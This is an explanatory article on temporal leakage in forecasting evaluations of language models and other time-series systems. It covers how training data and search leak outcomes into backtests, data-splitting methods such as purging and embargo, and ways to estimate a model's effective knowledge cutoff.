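# Temporal leakage in evaluations built from current events

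## What temporal leakage is and how it changes a score

Temporal leakage is a fault in forecasting tests in which a system has information from after the date of the forecast, but the test scores it as if it did not. Economists call the resulting error lookahead bias. The fault matters a great deal for large language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, because they learn from huge collections of web text that report how most past events turned out. Researchers test how well these models forecast elections, inflation figures, sports results and market prices, and a model that has already learned the result can answer correctly without forecasting.

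### One question and two models

Suppose a test question is whether US gross domestic product (GDP), the country's total output adjusted for inflation, will grow at an annual rate above 2.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) used the same threshold because growth has exceeded it in roughly half of past quarters, so neither answer is a safe guess. The answer must be a probability as of March 1, 2026. That day is the forecast date, and the answer may use only information that was public by then. The resolution date is the day the outcome becomes known, which here is when the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate, about a month after the quarter ends.

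A model's stated cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5* gives January 2026 for that model, and Anthropic lists June 2026 for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. A model's effective cutoff, the date up to which its answers show knowledge, can differ from its stated cutoff.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | Stated cutoff of Claude Fable 5 |
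| March 1, 2026 | Forecast date |
| March 31, 2026 | The quarter ends |
| Around the end of April 2026 | Resolution date |
| June 2026 | Stated cutoff of Claude Fable 5.2 |

When Fable 5 is tested closed-book, meaning without any search tool, it has to work from text that ends in January. The question is fair because the model has somewhat less to go on than an analyst had on March 1. The same question with the same forecast date is unfair for Fable 5.2, which learned from text written after the government had published the answer. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) points out that training data reach further forward with each release, so a test that was fair to one generation of models may be unfair to the next.

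A model with data up to mid-April would lack the GDP figure but would have the March employment report, which comes out on the first Friday of April, and probably the March retail sales. This information comes from after the forecast date, so it counts as leakage here. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which a question is exposed only if it resolves before the model's cutoff. The wider definition seems better for GDP, because monthly data reveal part of the answer before the official release.

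Whether a question is fair therefore depends on the model being tested, and a test that applies one cutoff date to several models can mislabel questions. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where traders bet on events. They labeled every question that resolved on or after June 30, 2025 as "post-cutoff". But they list Claude Sonnet 4.6's cutoff as January 2026, so the questions that resolved in the second half of 2025 are mislabeled for that model.

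### Backtests and live evaluations

In a backtest, a system is told to answer already resolved questions as of an earlier forecast date. A live evaluation records forecasts before the outcome exists and scores them afterwards.

In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a live evaluation on this same quarter, asking for the growth rate itself instead of a yes or no. Four models with web search gave hourly estimates from late March until the official release, and one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5, continued for five more days. The task stayed the same after the release, except that the answer was now on the web, and within a day GPT-5's estimates had settled on the published figure.

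In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call the live method the gold standard, but explain that researchers mostly use other methods because a live answer can take months or years to arrive. GDP provides only four answers a year, and models go out of date in the meantime. Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, weeks after the first-quarter GDP figure, so outside researchers could test it on the GDP question only with a backtest.

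A live test takes much more effort than a backtest. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) used both methods on US inflation with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was current when they set up the experiment in April 2024. For the live test, they sent the model the same request every hour from May 13, 2024 to June 30, 2025. For the backtest, they told it to assume dates between January 2019 and April 2024 and to use no later information. They submitted the backtest requests, which covered more than five years, over two days in October 2025.

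As Ye and colleagues stress, resolved market questions also let evaluators compare the model's answer with a human forecast from the same moment, because the market's price on the forecast date is still on record.

### How the outcome gets in

The outcome can reach a model through its weights, through its search results or through the selection of questions.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold whatever the model has learned. A search tool is another way for answers to leak. Fable 5 can be tested fairly without search, but if it can search the web in December 2026, it can look up the April figure. Testers try to prevent this with date filters, which are meant to return only pages published before a given day. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes search as compounding the risk from the weights, because later material gets past these filters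 when pages carry unreliable dates. The choice of questions can also give away the answers, since whoever assembles a backtest does so after the events. Sometimes a system can deduce an answer just from the question's presence in the test. For instance, someone who wrote GDP questions from headlines about surprisingly strong quarters would produce a test in which "yes" is usually right.

The route through the weights is the least visible of these, and Zhang and Stadie describe it as a chain of causes. Events in the US economy in early 2026 produced both the official growth figure and a great deal of text, including news reports of the figure, company results, central bank minutes and opinion columns. A model trained on that text picks up information about the outcome, even if nobody put the test question in its training data and even if the question had not been written yet. Some of the text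 gives the growth rate outright, which Zhang and Stadie call answer leakage. Other text, such as a report of factories cutting shifts that spring, only makes one answer more likely, which they call evidence leakage.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues add that giving a model only documents from before the forecast date does not remove the leakage, because the model may already have learned about later events in training. They give the example of a 2007 newspaper article on housing. A model trained only on text up to that year might classify the article's tone as optimistic, while one that has also learned about the 2008 financial crisis might call it negative.

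They tested how much a model can remember about GDP by asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with training data up to October 2023, for the first official estimate of US growth in each quarter since 1990. They gave it no other data. For quarters before the cutoff, its answers were off by 0.15 percentage points on average and fell on the correct side of 2.5 percent in 96 percent of 134 quarters. For quarters after the cutoff, the average error was 0.95 points and 40 percent fell on the correct side. The later sample has at most six quarters, too few to establish how well the model forecasts. The earlier result points to memory even without that comparison, because nobody forecasts three decades of quarterly growth that accurately.

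Memory of this kind is not always accurate, so although leakage mostly helps a score, a particular leaked fact can hurt it. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found that models know some recent statistics precisely, recall older ones less well, and mix first published figures with later revisions. That could matter for the GDP question, which resolves on the first estimate. If the agency later revised growth from 2.4 to 2.7 percent, a model that remembered the revised number would confidently give the wrong answer.

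The causal chain also explains why a common check for contaminated tests fails here. The check searches the training corpus for runs of words that match the test items. It works reasonably well for an exam question that someone has copied onto a website with its solution. But a news report giving the economy's first-quarter growth rate shares hardly any wording with the question about the 2.5 percent threshold, yet it reveals the answer. A word-for-word copy of the question, posted on a forecasting site in January, would trigger the check without revealing the outcome. *TEMPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason from a past date, similarly notes that a model can draw on general knowledge of what happened later without reproducing any text. In a backtest, every question that resolved before the cutoff is therefore suspect, whether or not the check finds a match.

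### What leakage does to a Brier score

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and averages the result over all questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given for question i, and oᵢ is its outcome. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

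Suppose a model gives a 0.7 probability that growth will exceed 2.5 percent. If it does, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If growth falls short, the score is 0.49. A well-calibrated forecaster who doesn't know the outcomes is right on 70 percent of its 70 percent forecasts, so it averages 0.21 on them (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). A model that recalls the outcome and answers with certainty scores 0.

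Partial recall improves a score disproportionately. If a faint trace of later news moves a forecast from 0.7 to 0.85, halfway to the true outcome of 1, the score drops from 0.09 to 0.0225, which is three quarters of the possible improvement. Zhang and Stadie show that this holds for any starting forecast, as long as the leaked information moves the forecast toward the true outcome. A backtest can therefore be badly inaccurate even when the model cannot state any of the results when asked.

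A Brier score is hard to interpret without a baseline because it depends so much on the questions. In the pool of markets from which Ye and colleagues drew their test, 83 percent of those with a yes-or-no result ended in "no". Answering 0.17 to every one of them would score about 0.14. Li and colleagues therefore compared their models with a constant forecast equal to the share of "yes" outcomes. On the questions they labeled post-cutoff, the constant forecast scored about 0.216 and the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, a small but real improvement. Sonnet 4.6, the model with the mislabeled questions, scored 0.189, no better than Claude Opus 4.1, whose cutoff was ten months earlier. Exposure to an outcome evidently does not guarantee that a model will recall it, perhaps because many small betting markets get little news coverage.

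The more demanding reference is the crowd forecast, the probability that a prediction market or a pool of human forecasters gave on the forecast date. Zhang and Stadie subtract the model's Brier score from the crowd's, so a positive number means the model did better. If the crowd gave 0.6 to strong growth and strong growth came, the crowd scores 0.16. A model that said 0.7 is ahead by 0.07, and one that recalled the figure is ahead by the full 0.16. Perfect recall would gain only 0.0025 if the crowd had said 0.95, but 0.64 if it had said 0.2. Leakage therefore raises the score most on upsets, which is a problem because beating the market on an upset also looks most like exceptional foresight.

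The crowd's probability has to come from the same day as the model's. A market price from the day before the GDP release reflects two months of data that nobody had on March 1, so comparing against it would make a model without leakage look worse than it is.

### Skill, recency and leakage

Zhang and Stadie divide a backtest score into skill, recency and leakage. Skill, which the test is meant to measure, is the ability to turn legitimately available information into good probabilities. Recency is legitimate knowledge that varies with how close a question lies to the model's cutoff. When Fable 5 answers a closed-book question about growth in the first quarter of 2026, it has fairly recent information about the economy. If it is asked on December 1 about the fourth quarter, its information is ten months old. It will probably do worse, though its skill is the same and no outcome has leaked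 in either case. Leakage is the illegitimate part, and score inflation is the amount by which leakage makes the measured score better than the model's legitimate information would allow. If a model would score 0.19 on a set of questions without leakage and a backtest gives it 0.12, the inflation is 0.07.

A backtest does not show what a model would have scored without leakage, as the inflation experiment by Alam and colleagues illustrates. In the backtest, GPT-4 Turbo's estimates followed actual inflation closely up to April 2023, which the researchers took as the model's cutoff, and compared well with the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's daily estimates. After that month the model's estimates drifted away from the true figures, although inflation had become much steadier, and the live forecasts were poor. Leakage may not explain the whole difference. The decline began in May 2023, a year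 before the live part started, and from then on the model had no outcomes left to recall and its knowledge was becoming outdated. By June 2025 its information was more than two years old, so even a model that had never memorized an inflation figure would have got worse. Zhang and Stadie prove that it is impossible to separate the effects of recency and leakage from scores alone, however many questions the backtest contains, because both depend on the same cutoff.

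## How machine learning splits data by time

Temporal leakage was a problem in statistics and machine learning long before language models, because any system that learns from dated examples can be trained on information from after the date of its predictions. The main defense is to split the data by date. The rules for doing this also apply to forecasting questions, but they are not enough when the system includes a model that someone else has already trained.

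### Why shuffling misleads

The ordinary way to split data ignores dates. A researcher shuffles the examples, trains a model on most of them and tests it on the rest. In k-fold cross-validation, a common refinement, the researcher cuts the shuffled data into k equal parts, tests on each part after training on the others, and averages the k scores. Both methods work well when the examples are independent and come from a source that doesn't change, as with a collection of animal photographs.

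Dated examples usually break both conditions. Suppose a weekly question asks whether the average US gasoline price will be above $3.50 on the following Monday. After shuffling, the training data will contain the answers for the Mondays on either side of most test questions. Because gasoline prices move slowly, a model can estimate the answer for June 15 from the answers for June 8 and June 22, but a real forecaster on June 8 would not have the June 22 answer.

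The problem gets worse when neighboring examples overlap. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a paper on predicting the next day's price movement, builds each input from a sliding window of recent trading days. Consecutive windows share nearly all their days, so a random split would put near-copies in both training and test data. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) adds that leakage can also occur in the steps around training, such as preparing the data and choosing a model's settings. For instance, if a researcher rescales every price by the average for the whole period, each training example contains a little information about later prices.

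Bergmeir and colleagues (2018), cited in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026), established that ordinary k-fold remains valid for models that predict a series only from its own past values, if their errors are uncorrelated. This exception is unlikely to cover questions about world events, since a single election or war can affect hundreds of them at once.

### Moving the boundary forward

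The standard alternative is to train on the past, test on the future, then move the boundary forward and repeat. Forecasters call this rolling-origin evaluation, where the origin is the date at which the model's data end. Paleka and colleagues cite Tashman (2000) as their reference for backtests of this general kind. With two years of test questions and a boundary that moves every six months, the rounds look like this:

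| Round | Train on data up to | Test on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 31, 2023 | January to June 2024 |
| 2 | June 30, 2024 | July to December 2024 |
| 3 | December 31, 2024 | January to June 2025 |
| 4 | June 30, 2025 | July to December 2025 |

The final score is the average over the rounds. The training data can grow each round, as here, or the researcher can drop the oldest months to keep its size constant.

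*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) applies this procedure to 100 forecasting tasks on numerical series such as energy demand and retail sales. It fixes a sequence of cutoffs, τ₁ < τ₂ < … < τ_W. At each cutoff the model receives all observations up to that date and forecasts the next H values, which gives W forecasts to score per series. The benchmark uses up to 20 cutoffs for datasets with fewer than ten series. It uses only one for the largest datasets, because they take more computation and their many series make up for the lack of repetition.

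Most projects also need data for choosing settings, and this data must come before the test period too. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026), which uses financial market data, gives each round at least 756 trading dates for training, 126 for validation and 126 for the test. It sets the alert thresholds on the validation period and does not use the test labels until the final evaluation. Moving the boundary produced five test periods between July 2009 and December 2011.

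Repeating the test has a further benefit for questions about world events. Paleka and colleagues explain that a forecaster working from September 2024 could have assumed one winner of the US presidential election and answered every question about 2025 accordingly. Half the time, the guess would have been right and the forecaster would have looked very skilled. They recommend several separate test periods, each with its own forecast date, so that the election is an unknown in only one of them.

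### Purging and embargo

Splitting examples by opening date can still leak later information into the training data if the examples take time to resolve. Suppose the test window runs from July 1 to September 30, 2025, and the training data include a question that opened on June 20 and resolved on July 15. The question opened before the test window, but its answer did not exist on July 1, so nobody training a model that day could have used it.

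Suppose the June 20 question asked whether the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, would close above 6,200 on July 15, and a test question from July 3 asks the same about July 18. A model that has learned the first answer has information about the market from twelve days after the test question's forecast date.

Purging removes such examples by dropping every training question whose span from opening to resolution overlaps the test window. An embargo also removes examples that come just after the window without overlapping it. It matters when cross-validation trains on data from both sides of the test window. The table shows which questions would remain under each approach, with a two-week embargo.

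| Opens | Resolves | Training on the past only | Training on both sides | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | June 10 | Keep | Keep | The answer was public before July 1 |
| January 15 | December 31 | Drop | Purge | The question spans the whole window |
| June 20 | July 15 | Drop | Purge | The answer depends on events in July |
| September 22 | October 20 | Drop | Purge | The question opened inside the window |
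| October 6 | October 24 | Drop | Embargo | Its background material describes late September |
| November 3 | November 28 | Drop | Keep | It opened well after the window |

*The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* credits Marcos López de Prado, a quantitative finance researcher, with systematizing purging and embargo in 2018. The underlying idea is older. In 1994, Burman and colleagues proposed deleting a neighborhood around each test point.

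The last row of the table shows the weakness of training on data from both before and after the test interval. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) purges five days before and after each test interval. This allows testing on every part of the dataset, but the paper acknowledges that the model sometimes trains on data from after the test. For some of its analyses, it therefore trains on an earlier period and tests on a later one. For questions about world events, this seems the only acceptable choice, because a question from November can easily mention what happened in August, and an embargo of a few weeks would not prevent that leak.

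The word "embargo" also has a looser use. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* trains only on earlier periods but uses the term for a gap of at least 20 trading days at the boundaries.

The required gap depends on how far back and ahead in time each example reaches. In *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, the inputs cover up to 60 past trading days and the forecasts cover up to 20 future ones. The gap must be longer than the full span of information that one training label can involve, and the paper sets it at 140 trading dates. Each round needs one gap before validation and another before the test, so the gaps take up 280 dates, more than the validation and test periods combined.

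Forecasting questions usually have exact opening and resolution dates, so a researcher can purge them one at a time and lose less data. But purging mostly removes long-running questions, because a question open for a year overlaps far more test windows than one open for a week. The purged training set will therefore contain relatively few examples of long-range forecasting.

### How much a random split can inflate a score

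Android malware detection is a well-documented case. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and new families keep appearing. A random split is likely to put at least one member of every family in the training data, so the classifier is rarely tested on unfamiliar kinds of malware, which it encounters constantly in actual use.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the effect on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 percent of them malware. They set three constraints for a fair test:

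- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- Within each test period, the harmless and malicious apps must come from the same dates. Otherwise a classifier can do well by recognizing old and new versions of Android.
- The share of malware in the test must be realistic, which they put at about 10 percent for Android.

They then compared ten-fold cross-validation with training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from 2015 and 2016. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged apps that are malware with the share of malware that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, repeated the comparison with 259,230 apps and two more years of test data. Each group tested a classifier called DREBIN and one other.

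| Study | Classifier | Ten-fold cross-validation | Trained on 2014, tested on later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendlebury and colleagues | DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Pendlebury and colleagues | MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Kan and colleagues | DREBIN | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Kan and colleagues | DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Leakage probably does not fully explain these very large drops. In cross-validation the classifier trained on nine tenths of the data from all years, while in the dated test it trained only on data from 2014 and went years without an update. A smaller training set and an aging model would lower the score even if the random split had leaked nothing. Separating leakage from other effects is also difficult with language models, as discussed earlier, because recency and leakage both depend on the cutoff.

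The larger study also shows that breaking the second constraint makes a test's result unreliable but doesn't always raise the classifier's score. In the 2018 experiment, taking harmless and malicious apps from different periods raised DREBIN's score from 0.58 to 0.77. In the 2024 experiment, a similar mismatch lowered it from 0.47 to 0.30.

Later work found that a correct split isn't enough to make results comparable. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared five classifiers on two datasets that met the constraints and covered the same years, and all five scored higher on the same dataset. Part of the problem was what the paper calls temporal luck, meaning that scores depend on which dates are used for the split. On the harder dataset, DREBIN averaged 0.63 over the year when it was trained on apps from 2016 and tested on apps from 2017, but 0.80 when both dates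 moved forward by a year. With the same change, MalScan rose from 0.53 to 0.83. MalScan beat DREBIN on this last split but lost to it on the three earlier ones, so a researcher who used only one split could have reported either as the better classifier. Chow and colleagues recommend moving the boundary and reporting the average and spread of the scores, much as in rolling-origin evaluation.

They also found that the choice of date matters. An app file carries a creation date, which attackers can change, and old malware often reappears in app stores years later. When they drew samples for the same years from the collection as it stood in 2019 and in 2025, they got different mixes of malware. They recommend using the date an app appeared in the store. *Self-Supervised Learning for Android Malware Detection on a Time-Stamped Dataset* (2026) also argues for using the market release date.

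Researchers do not follow this advice consistently. Chow and colleagues surveyed malware datasets and found that 95 percent broke at least three of their recommendations, some of which do not concern time. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still uses *TESSERACT* as its reference on the subject and says that temporal bias and unrealistic shares of malware invalidate a large fraction of published detection results.

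### Figures as first published

Economic and financial data can also leak later information, because agencies and companies revise their figures after publication. A backtest with a forecast date of March 1, 2026 can use US growth for the fourth quarter of 2025, but only the figure that was public on that date. A database downloaded in December 2026 may contain a revised figure. The row is still labeled "fourth quarter of 2025", so a split by quarter will not exclude the revised figure.

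Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, is an extreme example of revised data. Paleka and colleagues, citing a 2015 report by Ernest Breitschwerdt, describe how the company drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many data collections no longer report the original values. A backtest set in 2000 that uses such a collection would give the model revised earnings that no investor had at the time, revealing problems at a company that still looked profitable.

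The remedy is to keep every version of a figure along with its publication date. For US growth, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia maintains a dataset of the values as first released. Crane and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board and Carnegie Mellon University, used it to measure how much a language model mixes first-release and revised figures. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, for each quarter's growth rate ten times and averaged the answers. They asked for the first published figure in one set of requests and the fully revised figure in another.

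They then looked for the weighted average of the two published series that best matched the model's answers for 1980 to 2019:

| Figure requested | Weight on first figure | Weight on revised figure |
|---|---|---|
| First published | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Fully revised | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The model leaned only moderately toward the version Crane and colleagues had asked for. They suggest this is because much of its training text doesn't make clear which version the writer meant. The model's estimates of when figures had come out were also uncertain. For a typical day in the past, there was a good chance that it wrongly treated at least some major statistics as already public.

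A table of first published figures would correct the model's inputs, but not the blended figures in its weights.

### When the model arrives already trained

The splitting rules assume that the evaluator controls everything the model learns from. With a pretrained model, the developer has already done most of the training, often on data from the test period. The evaluator can purge every question that overlaps July 1 and still test a model that learned about July's events during pretraining.

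Temporal leakage also affects systems that use no text. Time-series foundation models are large networks trained on broad collections of numerical series, and they can forecast a new series without further training. *TS-Arena* (2026), which describes a live forecasting platform, distinguishes two ways in which they can learn about a test period: the training data may contain the test series itself, or a different series that moves with it. A model trained on a city's bus ridership for a given month has learned something about metro ridership in the same month, even if it was not trained on the metro data. A news report can leak information in a similar way when it suggests that an outcome is more likely without stating it.

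Fev-bench relies on disclosure to deal with the first route. Anyone who submits a pretrained model must report, for each task, whether its training data included any part of the dataset at the same frequency. If it did, Shchur and colleagues replace the model's result on that task with the score of Chronos-Bolt, which was not trained on any of the benchmark's datasets. Removing the task for only that model would mean comparing models on different tasks, and removing it for all models would shrink the benchmark with each submission.

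The reported overlap ranges from none for several models to 28 percent of tasks for Moirai-2.0, so more than a quarter of the results listed for Moirai-2.0 are from Chronos-Bolt. The substitution seems to have had little effect on the overall ranking. When Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai-2.0 and dropped the ten tasks on which any other model had reported overlap, the other models stayed in the same order.

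Shchur and colleagues argue that a public benchmark has no practical alternative to self-reporting, because no one can yet reliably detect whether a model was trained on a particular dataset. Their rule depends on developers knowing what they trained on and admitting it. It also covers only the benchmark's own datasets, so a developer who trained on the bus series could truthfully report no overlap with a metro task.

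TS-Arena closes both routes by requiring models to register forecasts before the data exist. In one challenge, on electricity consumption, a model receives the latest 1,000 values of ten series, recorded every 15 minutes. It has from 8:00 to 8:14 a.m. UTC to submit a forecast for the next day. The platform rejects late submissions and computes the errors once the actual values have come in. It also archives every version of its data, so researchers can check what data a model could have had when it made its forecast, before any corrections.

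The paper describes leakage as impossible by design. That is true as long as nobody publishes the values elsewhere before registration closes, which is easier to guarantee for electricity consumption than for a statistic that a government shares with some users early.

Shchur and colleagues object that live evaluations are poorly suited to developing models because developers usually have to wait for the results. The objection is weaker for TS-Arena's electricity forecasts, which cover only one or three days. Tournaments on world events use the same rule and have to accept the wait. Evaluators can instead regain control over the training data by using a dated model, a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date.

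### Training a forecaster on dated questions

Developers can also train models on resolved questions. They give a model a question and a past forecast date, compare the probability it gives with the outcome, and adjust the weights to reward good forecasts. Paleka and colleagues point out that the order of the questions then becomes a source of leakage.

Suppose a model's knowledge ends in December 2023, and the developer trains it on questions about 2024 with a forecast date of January 1, 2024. Early in training, the model learns who won the presidential election in November. Later it gets a question about who will win the party primaries that spring. It can work out the answer from the election result, because the winner must first have secured the nomination. The training then rewards the model for deducing earlier events from later ones, which doesn't help it forecast events that haven't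 happened.

Sorting the training questions by resolution date prevents the model from learning later outcomes before it forecasts earlier ones. But when the model reaches a question written ten months before a November election, it has already learned what happened through October, so it is forecasting only a few weeks ahead. Paleka and colleagues conclude that sorting teaches a model to forecast only over short periods. Sorting also works for only one pass through the data. Developers commonly repeat the questions in training, and by the start of the second pass the model has seen all the answers.

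Paleka and colleagues want a training method that penalizes memorizing events but do not offer one. A developer can at least keep this problem out of the final test by using only questions that opened after the last training question resolved. A good score on the training questions may be mostly memory, so the developer needs the later test to tell whether the model has learned to forecast.

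## Finding out when a model's knowledge ends

Evaluators who cannot control a model's training can still choose questions about events that happened after it. They need the earliest date on which a question can resolve without the model having learned the outcome. The stated cutoff is the natural starting point, but Paleka and colleagues warn that developers publish it to tell users when answers may be out of date, and do not guarantee that the model has learned nothing about later events.

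### What developers mean by a cutoff

Anthropic distinguishes the date a model's training data ends from the date up to which its knowledge is reliable. *Claude Haiku 4.5*, Anthropic's specification page for a small model from October 2025, lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of February 2025 and a "training data cutoff" of July 2025. According to a footnote in a 2025 version of Anthropic's documentation page *Models overview*, the training data for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, included public internet text through November 2024, but the model's knowledge was most extensive and reliable only up to the end of October. Training data probably has less coverage of the last months before a cutoff because people keep writing about an event long after it happens.

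A backtest needs the later date, since a single article can reveal who won an election. That date is easy to miss. Anthropic's model comparison table lists only February 2025 for Haiku 4.5, while its help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* gives February 2025 as the end of the public internet text, but also lists other sources, such as private data from third parties and data-labeling services. Those sources may account for the later material. An evaluator who relied on the comparison table would treat questions about events in those five months as safe, even though the training data could contain the answers.

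The help page also gives August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Li, Li and Cong listed January 2026 in their Polymarket test. If August is right, they mislabeled only the questions that resolved by the end of August, rather than all those from the second half of 2025. This may be another case where a model's reliable knowledge ends before its training data does, so January is the safer assumption.

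For some newer models, the two dates are the same. Anthropic gives January 2026 as both dates for Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 as both for Fable 5's successor.

Other developers usually publish one date, according to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), a comparison of their documentation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a "knowledge cutoff" of April 30, 2026, which could mean either of the two kinds of date Anthropic publishes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* says the model's data include third-party data and text from the company's own web crawler. These sources may not all end on the same day.

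Google gave a single cutoff date, January 2025, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) collected this and other stated cutoffs in *LLMLagBench* to compare them with the models' actual knowledge. They found no published cutoff for the Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon models they tested.

### How later information gets past the cutoff

Developers first train a model on a large collection of text (pretraining), then use example answers, human ratings and other data to turn it into a useful assistant (post-training). Paleka and colleagues note that a stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, in which case user ratings from later months can add a little newer information. Anthropic (2026) describes "substantial post-training" for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and says the training data may include user feedback and bug reports.

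Recent facts can also appear in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. Paleka and colleagues cite a leaked prompt from the Claude app, for a model with a cutoff of November 2024. It reportedly included the facts that Donald Trump had taken office on January 20, 2025, and that there were semiconductor export restrictions from that year. Evaluators can avoid this by using the developer's programming interface (API), which lets them write the system prompt themselves.

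It is harder to deal with knowledge that a model has but does not reveal when asked. Paleka and colleagues asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. When they added a system prompt giving its knowledge cutoff as November 2023 and asked again, it correctly answered that the two presidents had met on November 15 at a summit in San Francisco. According to Paleka and colleagues, the announcement of the meeting came only on November 8.

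They say they cannot confirm that this was leakage. News reports from October 2023 had already discussed a possible visit by Xi in November, so the answer could have been a guess at the most likely day. A single answer is also weak evidence. But the example shows that one sentence in the prompt can change how much knowledge a model appears to have. A model may have learned an event's outcome even if its answers deny any knowledge of the event.

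### Probing with dated texts

Researchers have looked for ways to measure an effective cutoff without relying on the developer's date. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i, given the tokens before it. Text that closely resembles the training data usually has low perplexity.

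Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version and averaged the results by month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5 percent. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. They also tested some older models on New York Times articles, grouped by month of publication. Perplexity rose in early 2020, when those models' web data ended.

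The Wikipedia test recovered the right date for three models trained on the Pile, a public dataset containing a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020. But RedPajama, another open model, had its lowest perplexity on article versions from 2019, even though its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

Cheng and colleagues searched the training data to find out why. Over 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Many had come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose new releases still contain a lot of old material. The developers had tried to remove duplicates but missed many, including copies with only small differences. A model's effective cutoff can therefore vary by source, depending on how many old copies of each it learned from.

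The perplexity test finds the period that the training text resembles most, but the safe date for a backtest depends on the latest text that could reveal an outcome. 2019 is therefore not a safe date for RedPajama. A model trained on a 2023 copy of Wikipedia may be able to name the winner of a 2022 election, even if most of its Wikipedia text is older. The test also requires access to the model's token probabilities, which limits it to open models, as Pęzik and colleagues point out.

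### Probing with dated questions

LLMLagBench needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models. Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions from them. They checked these by hand and kept 1,713, about seven per week, that nobody could reliably have answered before the event. One question was who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. They rejected questions about scheduled events, such as one about the date of Cinco de Mayo.

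Each model had to give a short answer or write "I don't know". A second language model graded the answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one, and its grades agreed closely with those of two human graders on 500 questions. Pęzik and colleagues then sorted the grades by event date and ran an algorithm that finds sudden changes, or breaks, in the average. The algorithm adds a break only if the improvement in fit outweighs a penalty, so researchers do not have to choose the number of breaks in advance.

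The table compares some of the results with the developers' dates and with the dates the models gave for themselves.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Detected drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
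| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Grok-3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |

The models' own answers about their knowledge cutoffs are unreliable. Grok-3 was wrong by about a year, and GPT-OSS-120B gave a date almost three years before the one from OpenAI, its developer.

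For backtests, the worrying cases are models whose knowledge extends past the developer's stated cutoff. Grok-3's scores dropped in mid-December 2024, a few weeks after its stated cutoff. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores fell in September 2021, as expected, but fell again seven months later, which suggests it had some knowledge of the months in between.

Some of the earlier drops may have little to do with training. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first drop may mark the end of an initial training phase. But at least eleven models from nine developers show a drop in the second half of February 2023. It seems unlikely that nine developers all changed their data in the same two weeks, so the questions may have become harder then.

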